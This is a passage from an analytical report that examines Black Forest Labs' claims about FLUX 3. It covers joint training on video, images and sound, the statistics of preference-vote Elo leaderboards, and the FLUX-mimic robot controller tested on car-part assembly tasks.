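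Human evaluations provide only limited support for the software's ratings. Six professional evaluators rated clips from three of the nine systems, and their preferences agreed well with the software's ratings. But a high correlation is easy to get with only three systems in each comparison.

### What larger studies say about transfer

Studies that train many small models can measure more systematically how one modality affects another. None reproduces FLUX 3's mix of video, images and sound, and their results differ on how much different modalities help.

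*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* reports 268 training runs on text, still images and audio, with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. These models predict the next token instead of using flow matching. The researchers describe the effect of one modality on another by changing how much the target's own data are worth:

effective data = actual data × exp(v · h)

Here h is the other modality's share of the training tokens, and v measures that modality's influence, which is positive if it helps and negative if it interferes. For images acting on audio, v is −0.795, so in an equal mix of the two, each audio token would be worth exp(−0.795 × 0.5), or about 0.67 of a token in training on audio alone.

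In the other direction, audio barely affected images. The estimate for v was 0.130, but it varied so much when the researchers left out one model size at a time that they treat it as no effect. For image generation, it was only 0.052. Audio made up about 1.6% of the tokens in the clips with sound that Chefer and colleagues used. At that share, even a v of 0.130 would make the visual data worth only about 0.2% more.

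Sharing the network hurt audio most. According to the fitted formula, images had the equivalent of 47% of the model's parameters when they supplied 10% of the tokens, while audio had 19% at the same share. In these experiments, training the two together harmed audio but not images, which contradicts the view that audio is easy to add and teaches the network about the visual world.

The study's audio was mostly speech, and its pictures had captions but no matching sounds. The researchers also expect the exact coefficients to change with the training objective and how a model turns data into tokens. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that adding any kind of audio helps, but they provide little evidence about video paired with its own soundtrack.

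#### Which weights the modalities share

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, a study from Meta, found more transfer. Its models predict text one token at a time and generate images by flow matching. The researchers kept image data fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Image generation improved even when the model had no prompt, so the gain can't come only from understanding instructions better. Training the model to describe images also made it better at generating them, while training it to generate images had little effect on its other abilities.

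By contrast, the scaling-law study found that text interfered with image generation, with a v of −0.716. Differences in architecture may explain some of this disagreement. Each transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Meta's models share the attention part but have separate feed-forward parts for text and images, and Meta's study found that this preserves cooperation and reduces competition. The scaling-law study used the same feed-forward networks for text, images and audio.

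BFL's research models share both parts, which makes competition between modalities more likely. The full FLUX 3 may divide its weights differently. If so, the trade-offs in the five mixed runs could be larger than those in the product.

Meta's researchers also found that training on text and images together from early on worked better than adding images later. This supports BFL's decision to include all three modalities from the beginning, though the experiments did not include audio.

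#### Why matched examples matter

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, examined what a network can learn only from matched examples. In one experiment, the network received images of four handwritten digits and recordings of four spoken digits, and had to give four answers. The first appeared only in the images, the second only in the recordings, and the third in both. The fourth was the last digit of the sum of one written and one spoken digit, so neither digit alone gave any clue to it. For example, a written 7 and a spoken 5 add up to 12, so the answer is 2.

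Unmatched images and recordings helped the network with the first three answers but never with the fourth, which required matched pairs. Its fourth answer stayed at chance until it had about 2,900 different pairs and had processed pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats.

The mixed runs in the Self-Flow paper used no matched pictures and sounds, so the network could not learn from them which sound a particular event makes. FLUX 3 has learned some of these links, since it generates speech that follows lip movements. It is still unclear how much they improve the picture.

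The digits experiment gives no reason for optimism on that point. When Ma and Narayanan tested the network with only images or only recordings, training on more pairs made no difference to the answers that appeared in one modality. It slightly worsened the answer that appeared in both, perhaps because the network had come to rely on both sources. But the spoken digits gave no information about the written ones, so this was a poor test of whether sound can reveal something hidden in a picture, such as the weight of a barrel.

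The order of the examples also mattered. When all the pairs came first, the network learned to add the digits and then forgot how. When they came last, it learned less than when pairs and single examples were mixed throughout. Chefer and colleagues put the matched clips last in their video-with-sound experiment, so it may understate what joint training can do.

### An experiment that would isolate joint training

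To find out whether joint training improves FLUX 3's images, BFL would need to train several otherwise identical models on different combinations of data. Comparing only two would not be enough, because adding a modality changes several things at once.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Video with its own sound, against the same clips without sound | Whether adding sound changes the quality of the video |
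| Video with its own sound, against the same clips with their soundtracks shuffled | Whether the match between picture and sound matters |
| Video with its own sound, against silent video trained with equal computing power | Whether sound is a better use of computing power than more training on video |
| Images, video and sound, against images alone | Whether the other modalities improve still images |

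Shuffling gives each clip a soundtrack from another clip. The network still has the same amount of audio to learn from, but that audio carries no information about what happens in the picture. If shuffled sound improves the videos as much as matching sound does, the argument about one underlying reality can't explain the gain.

All the models would need the same captions, to avoid the problem in the study by Wu and colleagues. Some training batches would also have to omit sound, so that every model could generate silent video in the final test. Otherwise, a better picture might come from the sound tokens available during generation rather than from what the network had learned about the visual world.

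BFL would have to run each comparison with both Self-Flow and plain flow matching. If sound helped equally with both, the benefit wouldn't depend on the training method. If it helped only with Self-Flow, that would support BFL's decision to combine joint training with Self-Flow, but would also mean that joint training isn't enough by itself.

The models would need enough matched clips to pass a threshold like the one in the digits experiment, and each modality would need a suitable error weight. Training at two or more sizes would show whether competition fades as networks grow, as the formula in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* predicts. Several runs with different random starting weights would also help, since the gains Wu and colleagues found are small enough for chance to matter.

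BFL already has suitable data for a research-scale test. Its 6 million research videos have separate descriptions of picture and sound, as well as combined ones. A positive result with 625 million parameters wouldn't guarantee the same gain in the full FLUX 3, but repeating the experiment at two or three model sizes would take far less compute than training the full model again without sound.

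## How people rated FLUX 3's videos and images

BFL's claim that FLUX 3 is a better product than most rivals is easier to test than its claim about joint training, because people can watch two clips and choose the one they prefer. BFL has run such tests itself, and two public websites, Arena and Artificial Analysis, collect votes on many companies' models.

### From votes to Elo scores

In a pairwise preference test, two models receive the same prompt, and a person who doesn't know which model made which clip picks the better one. A model's win rate is its share of the votes against one rival. When there are many models, testers usually give each an Elo score, a method borrowed from chess. They choose the scores so that the gaps between them fit all the votes as closely as possible. If model A is d points above model B, A should receive this share of the votes between them:

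p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The same formula turns a win rate into a gap:

d = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

For a win rate of 60%, p / (1 − p) is 1.5 and its logarithm is 0.176, so the gap is about 70 points. A win rate of 52% gives a gap of about 14 points.

Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, so each site has to choose a fixed point for its scale. On Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, from around August 2026, an older ByteDance model was fixed at 1,000. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had 1,192 points and Kling 3.0 Pro had 1,071. By October, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, Kling 3.0 Pro was fixed at 1,000 and Seedance 2.0 had 1,121. Seedance 2.0's score was 71 points lower, but its lead over Kling 3.0 Pro was still 121 points.

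### How many votes a small lead needs

Suppose FLUX 3 wins 520 of 1,000 votes against a rival. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p of n votes is

±1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here is about 3.1 percentage points. The true preference could be anywhere from 49% to 55%, so 52% cannot be told from a tie. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times lands heads at least 520 times in about one series out of nine. A result of 52% falls outside the margin only with about 2,400 votes or more, whereas for 60% about 100 are enough.

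This calculation treats every vote as independent. Ten people who judge the same pair of clips tend to agree, so their votes contain less information than ten votes on different pairs. If each pair gets ten votes and the correlation between those votes is 0.1, then 1,000 votes are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 526 independent votes. The margin then grows to 4.3 points.

PonPon's *AI Video Benchmarks Explained*, a vendor's guide, treats models within 30 to 50 Elo points as essentially tied. That is sensible advice for a buyer, since a 30-point lead means winning only 54% of the votes. But a small lead can still be real, and testers can confirm it with enough votes.

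### BFL's own video tests

For its July announcement, Black Forest Labs (BFL) compared FLUX 3 with eight rivals on 10-second 720p clips with sound, generated from text. The table's last two columns are calculated from BFL's win rates. BFL published no vote counts, so the ranges are illustrative and assume 1,000 independent votes per rival.

| Rival | Votes for FLUX 3 | Elo gap | 95% range with 1,000 votes |
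|---|---|---|---|
| Luma Ray 3.2 | 93% | 449 | 91–95% |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 77% | 210 | 74–80% |
| Grok Imagine Video (xAI) | up to 69% | up to 139 | 66–72% |
| Kling v3 Pro | 60% | 70 | 57–63% |
| Happy Horse v1 (Alibaba) | 59% | 63 | 56–62% |
| Happy Horse 1.1 (Alibaba) | 57% | 49 | 54–60% |
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | 52% | 14 | 49–55% |
| Gemini Omni Flash (Google) | 52% | 14 | 49–55% |

Chance can't explain the leads over Luma and Runway unless BFL collected very few votes. The two results of 52% are compatible with a tie, and BFL called the whole evaluation preliminary. The "up to" in the result for Grok suggests that BFL ran several comparisons and reported the best one, but BFL didn't explain the phrase.

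Even a large lead over Luma or Runway may simply reflect that FLUX 3's clips had sound and some of theirs didn't. Neither rival appears on the boards for video with sound that Artificial Analysis published around June and August, and BFL doesn't say whether their clips had soundtracks. The choice of 720p, FLUX 3's native resolution, may also have helped FLUX 3, because any rival that can produce finer detail couldn't show it.

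The July win rates would probably also have been different with other prompts and voters. BFL's figures imply that Happy Horse v1 is about 49 points below Seedance 2.0, but the two were level at 1,211 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* shortly before FLUX 3's launch. BFL's figures also imply a gap of 56 points between Seedance 2.0 and Kling, less than half the 118 points on the public leaderboard.

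In August BFL tested the version it was releasing, this time comparing every model with every other and calculating Elo scores. FLUX 3 came first in text-to-video with 1,135 points, which BFL described as a solid lead. In image-to-video, where a model animates a given picture, BFL reported a tie with Seedance 2.0 and wins over the other leading models. The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available* puts FLUX 3 first in that test too, with 1,051 points. Both can be right if FLUX 3's lead was smaller than the margin of error. BFL's text again gives no vote counts, so outsiders cannot calculate that margin.

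### FLUX 3 Video on the public boards

Visitors to Arena vote on pairs of anonymous clips. By 12 May, Arena (2026) had 420,893 votes on 39 text-to-video models, and a ByteDance model led with 1,457 ± 9 points from 22,185 votes. Agentpedia reports that by 10 June, Gemini Omni Flash led with 1,527 ± 14 points, though this score was preliminary because it came from only 2,649 votes. Seedance 2.0 followed with 1,466 ± 8 points from 34,319 votes.

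FLUX 3 Video joined the board around its August release. According to Daily News' *Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 Video Model Ranks #2 on Text-to-Video Arena*, an unsigned summary, it was second with 1,496 points, 16 behind Gemini Omni Flash. At that gap, Google's model would win about 52% of the votes between the two. Daily News gives no vote count, but if FLUX 3's margin of error was about as wide as Gemini Omni Flash's had been in June, the two models could have been tied.

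FLUX 3's second place in August is a poor guide to its rank in December, because models can fall quickly on Arena's video board. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家, reported that Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered the board in the top three in the week of 31 August. Ten weeks later, in the week of 9 November, IT之家 listed Wan 3.0 in eighth place, behind Seedance 2.0 in sixth and the newer Seedance 2.5 in seventh.

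Artificial Analysis provides firmer numbers, though for image-to-video rather than text-to-video. On its boards with sound, only evaluators it has vetted can vote, and they don't know which model made which clip. The October board had these models at the top:

| Place | Model | Elo | Votes | Places within the margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniMax H3 | 1,140 ± 16 | 4,209 | 1–6 |
| 2 | FLUX 3 Max | 1,138 ± 15 | 5,054 | 1–6 |
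| 3 | Seedance 2.5 | 1,138 ± 17 | 3,688 | 1–7 |
| 4 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1,132 ± 17 | 3,368 | 1–7 |
| 5 | Wan 3.0 | 1,127 ± 16 | 5,144 | 1–7 |
| 6 | MiniMax H3 Max | 1,125 ± 17 | 3,476 | 1–7 |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | 1,121 ± 18 | 2,799 | 2–7 |
| 8 | FLUX 3 | 1,086 ± 16 | 4,170 | 8 |
| 9 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1,067 ± 17 | 3,463 | 9–10 |

FLUX 3, listed as a July 2026 model, was clearly behind the leading group. It scored 35 points below Seedance 2.0, which means it would win about 45% of the votes against that model. The margin of error for the difference is roughly 24 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. This result contradicts the tie that BFL reported in August for the same task.

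FLUX 3 Max, listed as an October release, did much better. It was level with the best models, including Seedance 2.5, released in the same month as FLUX 3. Artificial Analysis listed FLUX 3 Max at $2.55 per minute of video, compared with $34.12 for Seedance 2.5. The site says its prices are for 1080p but lists FLUX 3 Max as a 720p model, so the two prices may not be directly comparable.

Four of BFL's July rivals were also on the October board, so it is possible to compare BFL's win rates with those implied by the public scores:

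| Rival | BFL, July, text-to-video | Artificial Analysis, October, image-to-video |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 Pro | 60% | 62% |
| Happy Horse 1.0 | 59% | 56% |
| Happy Horse 1.1 | 57% | 54% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 52% | 45% |

The tasks differ, and BFL kept developing FLUX 3 after July, so an exact match would be surprising. The public votes still support BFL's claim that FLUX 3 beats Kling and Happy Horse, but not its claim that FLUX 3 was as good as the best model of the time, at least for animating pictures.

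MiniMax H3, the model in first place, has open weights. It also leads Artificial Analysis' list of open models, *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, with a score of 1,159 ± 13 from 8,225 votes. BFL can't appear on that list until it releases open weights for a video model, as it promised to do with FLUX 3 Dev.

### Ratings of the image models

BFL's earlier image models ranked high on public leaderboards. In February 2026, FLUX.2 Max was fifth among Arena's text-to-image models with 1,169 ± 4 points from 47,290 votes, according to a copy of the rankings in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*. The leader, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, had 1,248 points, a 79-point lead that corresponds to winning 61% of the votes against FLUX.2 Max.

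In July, Black Forest Labs reported that FLUX 3, still in training, handled complex prompts and lettering significantly better than earlier FLUX models, but gave no figures. When it released FLUX 3.1 Image in December, the company wrote that the model "moves up 14 places from FLUX 3 Image" in third-party Elo rankings and scores above Google's Nano Banana 2.1. The charts beside this claim use scores from Artificial Analysis.

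BFL's text doesn't give the rank of either model, but by BFL's claim FLUX 3 Image was 14 places below FLUX 3.1 Image, so it was fifteenth at best. The ranking also included rivals newer than FLUX 3 Image. This doesn't mean it was worse than FLUX.2 Max, which placed fifth on another site against an earlier set of models.

A rise of 14 places can also mean a large or small improvement. On the text-to-video board from before FLUX 3's launch, 112 Elo points separated second place from third, while 33 separated third from fourteenth. A model could have climbed those 11 places by raising its share of the votes against the same opponent from 50% to 55%. Readers can't judge the size of the improvement unless BFL publishes the two Elo scores and their margins in its text.

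Black Forest Labs (BFL) tested its small open model Klein internally and ranked it first in text-to-image, image editing and generation from several reference pictures. Klein, whose image generator has 5.6 billion parameters, beat two larger open models, Qwen-Image 2.1 (7 billion) and Krea 2 (12.9 billion). Krea 2 doesn't edit images, so it wasn't in the editing test. Klein also beat two closed models, Ideogram V4.5 and BFL's own FLUX.2 Pro.

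BFL also compared Klein with its predecessor, FLUX.2 Klein 9B. The new model has 38% fewer parameters but scored 91 Elo points higher in text-to-image and 70 higher in editing, equivalent to winning 63% and 60% of the votes. BFL's text gives no vote counts here either, but it takes far fewer votes to distinguish leads of this size from chance than it does for a 52% result.

The speed comparison is less fair because BFL timed Klein on its own servers but timed the other models from the user's end, which added network delays to their times. Klein took 4.54 seconds to make an image from text and 7.18 seconds to edit one.

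### Why good ratings don't establish the case for joint training

Klein's lead over its predecessor is not enough to confirm BFL's claim, in the same post, that video and audio improve still images. The two models have more in common than FLUX 3 and Seedance do, since they come from one company and do the same job, but BFL also changed the training method, the computing power and the amount of data between them. If Klein's prompt rewriter was on during the tests, it would also have raised Klein's ratings by improving its pictures.

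Ratings can vary widely within the FLUX family. The newer FLUX 3 Max is 52 points above FLUX 3 on the October video board, a larger gap than between FLUX 3 and Seedance 2.0. BFL's next image model climbed 14 places in two months, and BFL describes it as faster and more precise at editing. If all these models learned from the same three modalities, something else must explain the improvements, such as longer training, a larger network or better tuning.

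Poor ratings wouldn't refute the thesis either, because a rival may win because it was trained with more data or computing power. Many of the rival video models also generate sound, and their developers may train them on picture and sound together, so FLUX 3's wins and losses don't test joint training against separate training.

Votes on clips with sound also reflect both the visuals and the soundtrack. On Artificial Analysis' earlier text-to-video leaderboards, Happy Horse 1.0 led Seedance 2.0 by 84 points when the clips were silent, but the two models tied when the clips had sound. Voters may similarly prefer FLUX 3 because its speech sounds natural, even if training on audio did not improve its visuals. Having voters rate the same FLUX 3 clips with and without sound would show how much the soundtrack contributes to the ratings, but not whether training on audio changed the visuals.

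To test whether training with sound affects how people rate the picture, people would have to vote on muted clips from two models that BFL had trained identically except for the sound. If the true preference rate for the model trained with sound were 52%, about 4,900 independent votes would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Artificial Analysis collected slightly more votes than that on FLUX 3 Max alone within a month of adding it to the leaderboard.

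## Robot control as a test of the shared backbone

Robot control tests whether the backbone represents a scene in a form that a robot controller can use. People who vote on clips can judge only whether they look right. If the representation is usable, a small added network should need little training to turn the backbone's features into movements. Otherwise, the added network has to learn the physics from robot demonstrations, which are slow and expensive to collect.

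Black Forest Labs has trained FLUX 3 itself to predict actions, but most of the published evidence from real robots concerns FLUX-mimic, the controller that the Zurich company Mimic Robotics built on the video backbone.

### Teaching FLUX 3 itself to predict actions

Black Forest Labs (BFL) added action prediction to a large training run and tracked how people rated the model's videos. BFL reports that text-to-video and image-to-video ratings fell by up to 10% at first but had recovered after 3,500 steps, by which point the model could also predict actions. Actions were therefore added later in this run, although the wording of the press release, *Black Forest Labs Unveils FLUX 3*, implies otherwise.

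Robin Rombach, BFL's chief executive, told VentureBeat that "each training modality strengthens the others", but the model's ratings only recovered to their earlier level. Learning actions may even have held them back. If the model kept training on video during the 3,500 steps, its ratings might have risen without the actions. To find out, BFL would need to train a second copy of the model for equally long on video alone. If that copy ended up 3% better than before, learning actions would have held the ratings back by 3%, a loss that BFL's chart would not show.

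BFL also does not report how many examples each step contained, what share of them were actions, or how well the model controlled a robot afterwards. If actions made up very little of the training, the model could easily recover its video quality and still control a robot poorly.

#### Simulated tests with a small model

BFL's work on robot control began with two networks of 625 million parameters, already trained on images, video and music, one with Self-Flow and the other with plain flow matching. Chefer and colleagues trained both further on 73,500 episodes from RT-1, a set of recordings of a robot arm handling everyday objects. Given one picture and an instruction, each network had to predict 49 frames of video and six actions. Each action is a list of seven numbers, one of which controls the gripper.

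The team then tested the networks in SIMPLER, a simulator designed to predict how controllers will perform on real robots. The simulated arm carried out the six actions, the simulator drew the new scene, and the network predicted six more. Every 10,000 training steps, the team ran a set of 50 attempts twice. The set had 15 attempts at picking up a can, 18 at opening or closing a drawer, 10 at moving one object near another, and 7 at opening a drawer and putting an object inside.

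After 30,000 steps, the Self-Flow network did better at all four kinds of task, and the other network had never put an object in the drawer. By 100,000 steps, the two did about equally well at handling the can and at opening or closing the drawer, but Self-Flow still had a clear lead on tasks with two objects or two stages.

That lead rests on only 14 attempts at the two-stage task per checkpoint, so one success more or less changes the rate by 7 percentage points. But Self-Flow's average across the four kinds of task was higher throughout training, so luck in a single test is unlikely to explain the lead.

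The experiment doesn't test joint training, because both networks had learned the same three modalities.

FLUX 3 Action, the 7-billion-parameter model that BFL released in September, allows more outside testing. In July, BFL had planned to offer action prediction through selected partners. Now that the weights are public, other researchers can freeze the network, train small decoders on its features and measure how easily they can extract positions and movements.

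### The forerunner of FLUX-mimic

The idea behind FLUX-mimic is older than FLUX 3. In *mimic-video*, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025) attached an action decoder to Cosmos-Predict2, an open video model with 2 billion parameters that does not generate sound, and called the result a video-action model. The more common vision-language-action model starts from a network trained on still images and text, so it has to learn how things move from robot data.

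Pai and colleagues first adapted the video model to robot footage, then froze it and trained the decoder from scratch. The decoder has 500 million parameters, according to the 2026 conference version of their paper.

In one experiment, the decoder received features computed from a recording of what actually happened next, instead of the video model's prediction. The success rate in simulation was then almost perfect, even when the video model had not been adapted to robot footage. The features therefore contain enough information to work out the movements if the predicted future is right. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the recording shows the arm making the movements that the decoder has to output.

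#### Why one step is enough

A working robot has no recording of the future, so the video model has to predict it. Generating the whole video at every decision would be slow, and Pai and colleagues found it unnecessary. In their SIMPLER tests, average success was highest when they ran the video model only once per decision, with the future frames still pure noise.

A video predicted from pure noise would look blurry, but the features used to make it can still indicate roughly where the arm and the object should go. Pai and colleagues suspect that fully generated frames do worse because they contain errors that the decoder never encountered in training. The best noise level varied by task, and choosing it separately for each task raised average success from 46.9% to 56.3%.

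The experiment with recorded futures complicates BFL's argument that better video means better control. It suggests that a controller benefits when the model predicts the right event, and that sharper frames don't help when the prediction is wrong.

#### Where the tenfold figure comes from

BFL cites *mimic-video* for the claim that video-action models can learn from up to ten times less robot data. The figure comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The paper compares its video-action model with a vision-language-action model that has the same kind of decoder and the same training data. With all the data, the video-action model succeeded 93.9% of the time and the vision-language-action model 85.9%. With a tenth of the action data, the video-action model matched the other model's best result, and with one demonstration per task it reached 77%.

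Because so much else was the same, this is good evidence that pretraining on video can teach a controller more than pretraining on images and text. The rival was modelled on π0.5, a controller from the company Physical Intelligence, but lacked that controller's large-scale robot training. One published model in the comparison, which had extra robot training, scored 96.9%, higher than *mimic-video*.

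BFL says FLUX-mimic combines this saving with another from Self-Flow, which reached a given success rate in half the training steps in the RT-1 experiment. Halving the steps saves computing time, but both networks trained on the same 73,500 episodes, so the experiment didn't test whether Self-Flow needs fewer demonstrations.

### How FLUX-mimic turns predictions into movements

FLUX-mimic has two parts, the FLUX 3 video backbone and a smaller transformer that its developers call the action expert. Chisari and colleagues describe how they work together:

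1. The backbone receives five recent video frames, a written instruction and noise in place of the next eight frames. At five frames a second, those eight frames cover 1.6 seconds.
2. It runs once, as if taking the first of many steps towards a finished video. The program keeps the features from every layer.
3. The action expert receives the robot's current state and noise in place of the next 20 actions. It has as many layers as the backbone, and each of its layers attends to the features of the matching backbone layer.
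4. The expert removes the noise from the actions by flow matching. Only this smaller network has to run repeatedly, because the backbone's features stay the same.
5. The robot carries out the first eight actions, and the system then switches to a newer plan.

While the expert learns from demonstrations, the backbone keeps learning too. The team adds the two velocity errors with equal weight:

L = L_action + L_video

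BFL and Mimic both describe the added network as small, but it is a transformer as deep as the backbone. A linear probe can only use information that is already easy to decode, whereas a transformer that deep can do a lot of the decoding itself, especially when training also adjusts the backbone to suit it. The success of FLUX-mimic therefore shows that the backbone's features are useful, but not that they are easy to decode.

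### Tests with car parts

The team examined car factories, found about 40 manual jobs that might suit a robot, and recorded 31 of them. Operators who controlled robots remotely supplied about 219 hours of recordings. People doing the work by hand, with cameras on their gloves and torsos, supplied another 77 hours. The recordings of manual work include no robot actions, so only the backbone could learn from them.

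Four of the jobs served as tests. The robot had to mount a control unit on a bracket, insert a control unit into a tight fixture, sort soft foam covers into slots (kitting), and clip a cable into three places on a door panel. The main tests used two Franka arms with dexterous hands. An attempt succeeded only if the robot finished the whole job, and the team stopped any attempt that went 30 seconds without progress.

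The team compared FLUX-mimic with π0.5, which it trained further on the test tasks, and with small flow-matching policies (networks that choose a robot's actions), each trained on a single task. The table shows full successes.

| Task | Attempts per method | Single-task policy | π0.5 | FLUX-mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting a control unit | 20 | 50% | 0% | 85% |
| Inserting it into a fixture | 20 | 35% | 30% | 85% |
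| Kitting soft parts | 20 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| Routing a cable | 18 | 56% | 6% | 61% |
| Average | | 52.6% | 27.6% | 82.8% |

FLUX-mimic's overall lead is too large to attribute to chance, but some of the individual results are uncertain. On the cable task, it succeeded 11 times and the single-task policy 10 times. Its 20 successes in 20 kitting attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%.

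Beating π0.5 on this robot is a weak test, because small policies with no earlier robot training did better than it. π0.5 often placed the metal bracket and picked up the control unit, then failed at the precise final step. Most of its earlier training involved robots with two-finger grippers, and the team had to give it a new layer to control the hands.

FLUX-mimic lost its lead over π0.5 on two Trossen arms with two-finger grippers. It succeeded in 50% of attempts at mounting the control unit and 70% at inserting it, while π0.5 succeeded in 60% at both. Each method had 20 attempts per task, so they differed by only two successes on each task. π0.5 benefited from familiar hardware, but FLUX-mimic also did much worse at mounting than it had with the Franka hands. Evidently, a model with a general understanding of the scene still has to learn how a particular robot moves.

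#### Learning from fewer demonstrations

FLUX-mimic's advantage was clearest when action data were scarce. For the kitting task, the team trained each method on between 1 and 32 hours of demonstrations and tested each trained policy 40 times. With one hour of data, FLUX-mimic succeeded in 45% of attempts, compared with 7.5% for the single-task policy and 2.5% for π0.5. It reached 77.5% with two hours and 95% with eight.

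The other two models needed all 32 hours of data to reach 70% and 82.5%. FLUX-mimic did better than either with a quarter of the data, a real-world saving in the same direction as the tenfold saving reported in *mimic-video*. When all the models had 32 hours, FLUX-mimic succeeded 37 times and π0.5 33 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

But the hours include only the demonstrations used to train the controller. The backbone's pretraining had already included far more than one hour of footage of this task, placing foam covers into slots. A manufacturer could still benefit, because filming people at work is cheaper than recording robot actions. The experiment doesn't show how FLUX-mimic would perform with one hour of action data on a task that is absent from the backbone's video.

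Mimic told Robotics 24/7 that as little as 30 minutes of robot data can be enough, depending on the task's difficulty, where earlier approaches needed 30 hours or more (*mimic robotics introduces FLUX-mimic, bringing frontier Video-Action Models to Audi factory floor*, 2026). In the kitting test, the robot succeeded less than half the time with an hour of data.

### Does it work with a frozen backbone?

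Freezing the backbone's weights would be the most direct test of BFL's thesis, because the action decoder would have to work with what the backbone learned from video. BFL reported in July that a decoder trained this way outperformed earlier vision-language-action models, which failed when their own backbones were frozen. Training the backbone together with the decoder gave the best results. BFL based each model's score on 20 trials.

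Air Street, an investor in Black Forest Labs, published some figures from that early round in its article *FLUX 3: from video generation to robot control* (2026). FLUX-mimic succeeded in 95% of attempts at kitting soft parts, compared with 55% for π0.5 and 70% for a policy trained specifically for the task. With its backbone frozen, π0.5 never succeeded. Air Street describes FLUX-mimic with a frozen backbone as "competitive" but gives no success rate for it.

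By November, π0.5 had improved to 75% on soft-part kitting when trained on several tasks, and to 82.5% when trained on that task alone. FLUX-mimic had little room to improve. Differences in the data or the test may explain π0.5's higher scores, but the July gap of 40 percentage points probably overstated FLUX-mimic's advantage.

Freezing the backbone also doesn't reveal what it learned beforehand. The test is less demanding if the backbone had already trained on footage of foam covers, as the November backbone had.

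The November paper contains no test with a frozen backbone, but Chisari and colleagues did retrain FLUX-mimic on the action error alone, without the video error, and let the backbone change as before. Success at kitting fell from 20 out of 20 to 13 out of 20. If the video error made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100 such experiments.

At 65%, this version did no better than π0.5 or the single-task policy, so starting from FLUX 3 was not enough to produce an advantage on this task. The team had to keep training the network to predict video while it learned to act, possibly because training on actions alone damages the useful features. Freezing the backbone would prevent that damage, so the July result and this one may both be right. The team could check this by adding a frozen version to the same experiment.

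#### Recovering from a missed grasp

BFL also cites FLUX-mimic's recovery from missed grasps as a sign of physical understanding. When the model misses, it tries again and completes the task. BFL argues that demonstrations can't cover every mistake, so a recovery that nobody demonstrated must come from what the model has learned about the world.

The controller may simply be repeating the grasp without representing that anything went wrong. After a miss, the scene looks much as it did before the attempt, with an open hand above a part, so a controller that checks its cameras regularly would try the same grasp again. Human operators also miss and correct themselves, so their demonstrations may contain recoveries. A better test would be a mistake that leaves the scene looking quite different, such as a part that has fallen on its side, and that has no similar case in the demonstrations.

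### Reaction time

A robot has to act while its picture of the scene is still accurate. BFL says the optimised backbone turns camera input into features in less than 80 milliseconds on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Mimic's complete system reacts in 101 milliseconds. It can react this quickly because the backbone runs only once per plan. At 80 milliseconds a pass, a video that needed 50 steps would take four seconds.

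The system prepares its next plan while the robot is still carrying out the current one, which avoids pauses. However, the robot may take longer than 101 milliseconds to react to a surprise. If a part slips just after the system has read its cameras, the robot may continue with an outdated plan until the next one takes over. In the November tests, FLUX-mimic predicted 15 actions per second and the robot used the first eight of each plan, or about half a second of movement.

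BFL credits some of the speed to Self-Flow. It argues that better representations let a network reach the same quality with fewer layers, which makes it faster. Its evidence is a chart of CLIP scores, which measure how well a generated picture fits its text. But a network that can draw what a caption describes with fewer layers may need more to locate a small part precisely. BFL hasn't published a comparison of robot success at different depths.

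### What is known about Audi's use

Audi's Production Lab says it has been "testing and deploying" FLUX-mimic. Christoph Schneider of the lab says the robots' work with soft parts would have been impossible with conventional robotics. BFL lists the jobs as sorting parts into trays, inserting control units, assembling components and handling seals and cables. All About Industries' *ETH Spin-Off Brings AI-Assisted Fine Motor Skills to Audi Production*, based on a press release, shows a robot working on car doors and says the system runs on the factory's own computers, without a permanent cloud connection.

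Other statements from the companies are more cautious than the word "deploying", which suggests routine production. According to Robotics 24/7, Audi and Mimic are "exploring" how such models could reduce engineering effort and robot setup time. Mimic's co-founder Stephan-Daniel Gravert said the company wants to prove that FLUX-mimic can meet the demands of real production lines, which implies that it hadn't yet proved this in July.

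None of these accounts gives the number of robots at Audi, their hours of operation, their speed compared with a worker's, or how often someone has to intervene. The measured results come from Mimic's work with a different carmaker, BMW, and from a dedicated test cell with uniform lighting and background. A success rate of 85% there means roughly one failure in every seven attempts, which would keep a worker busy correcting the robot on a production line.

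### Would video alone do as well?

None of the robot experiments tests whether learning from audio made FLUX 3 a better starting point for a controller. The listed sensors on FLUX-mimic's robots include cameras but no microphones, so audio could have helped only by improving what the backbone learned about the visible world during pretraining.

Other controllers, including *mimic-video* and *Flex-π*, do well with backbones that were not trained on audio. Flex-π has 6 billion parameters and starts from the video generator Wan2.2. Its developers trained it on about 500 hours of robot recordings, then on demonstrations of each task. On a real two-armed robot, its success rates were two to six times those of π0.5 and two other controllers. Flex-π and FLUX-mimic have never been tested on the same tasks, so it is not known which is better, but Flex-π's results show that a controller can beat π0.5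 by a wide margin without a backbone trained on audio.

Besides learning from ordinary video, Flex-π is trained to predict the position in space of each visible point and DINOv3 features that help identify objects. Both additions improved its success, even when it didn't generate these predictions while controlling the robot. At first glance, this seems to support BFL's view that learning several descriptions of the same reality is better than learning just one.

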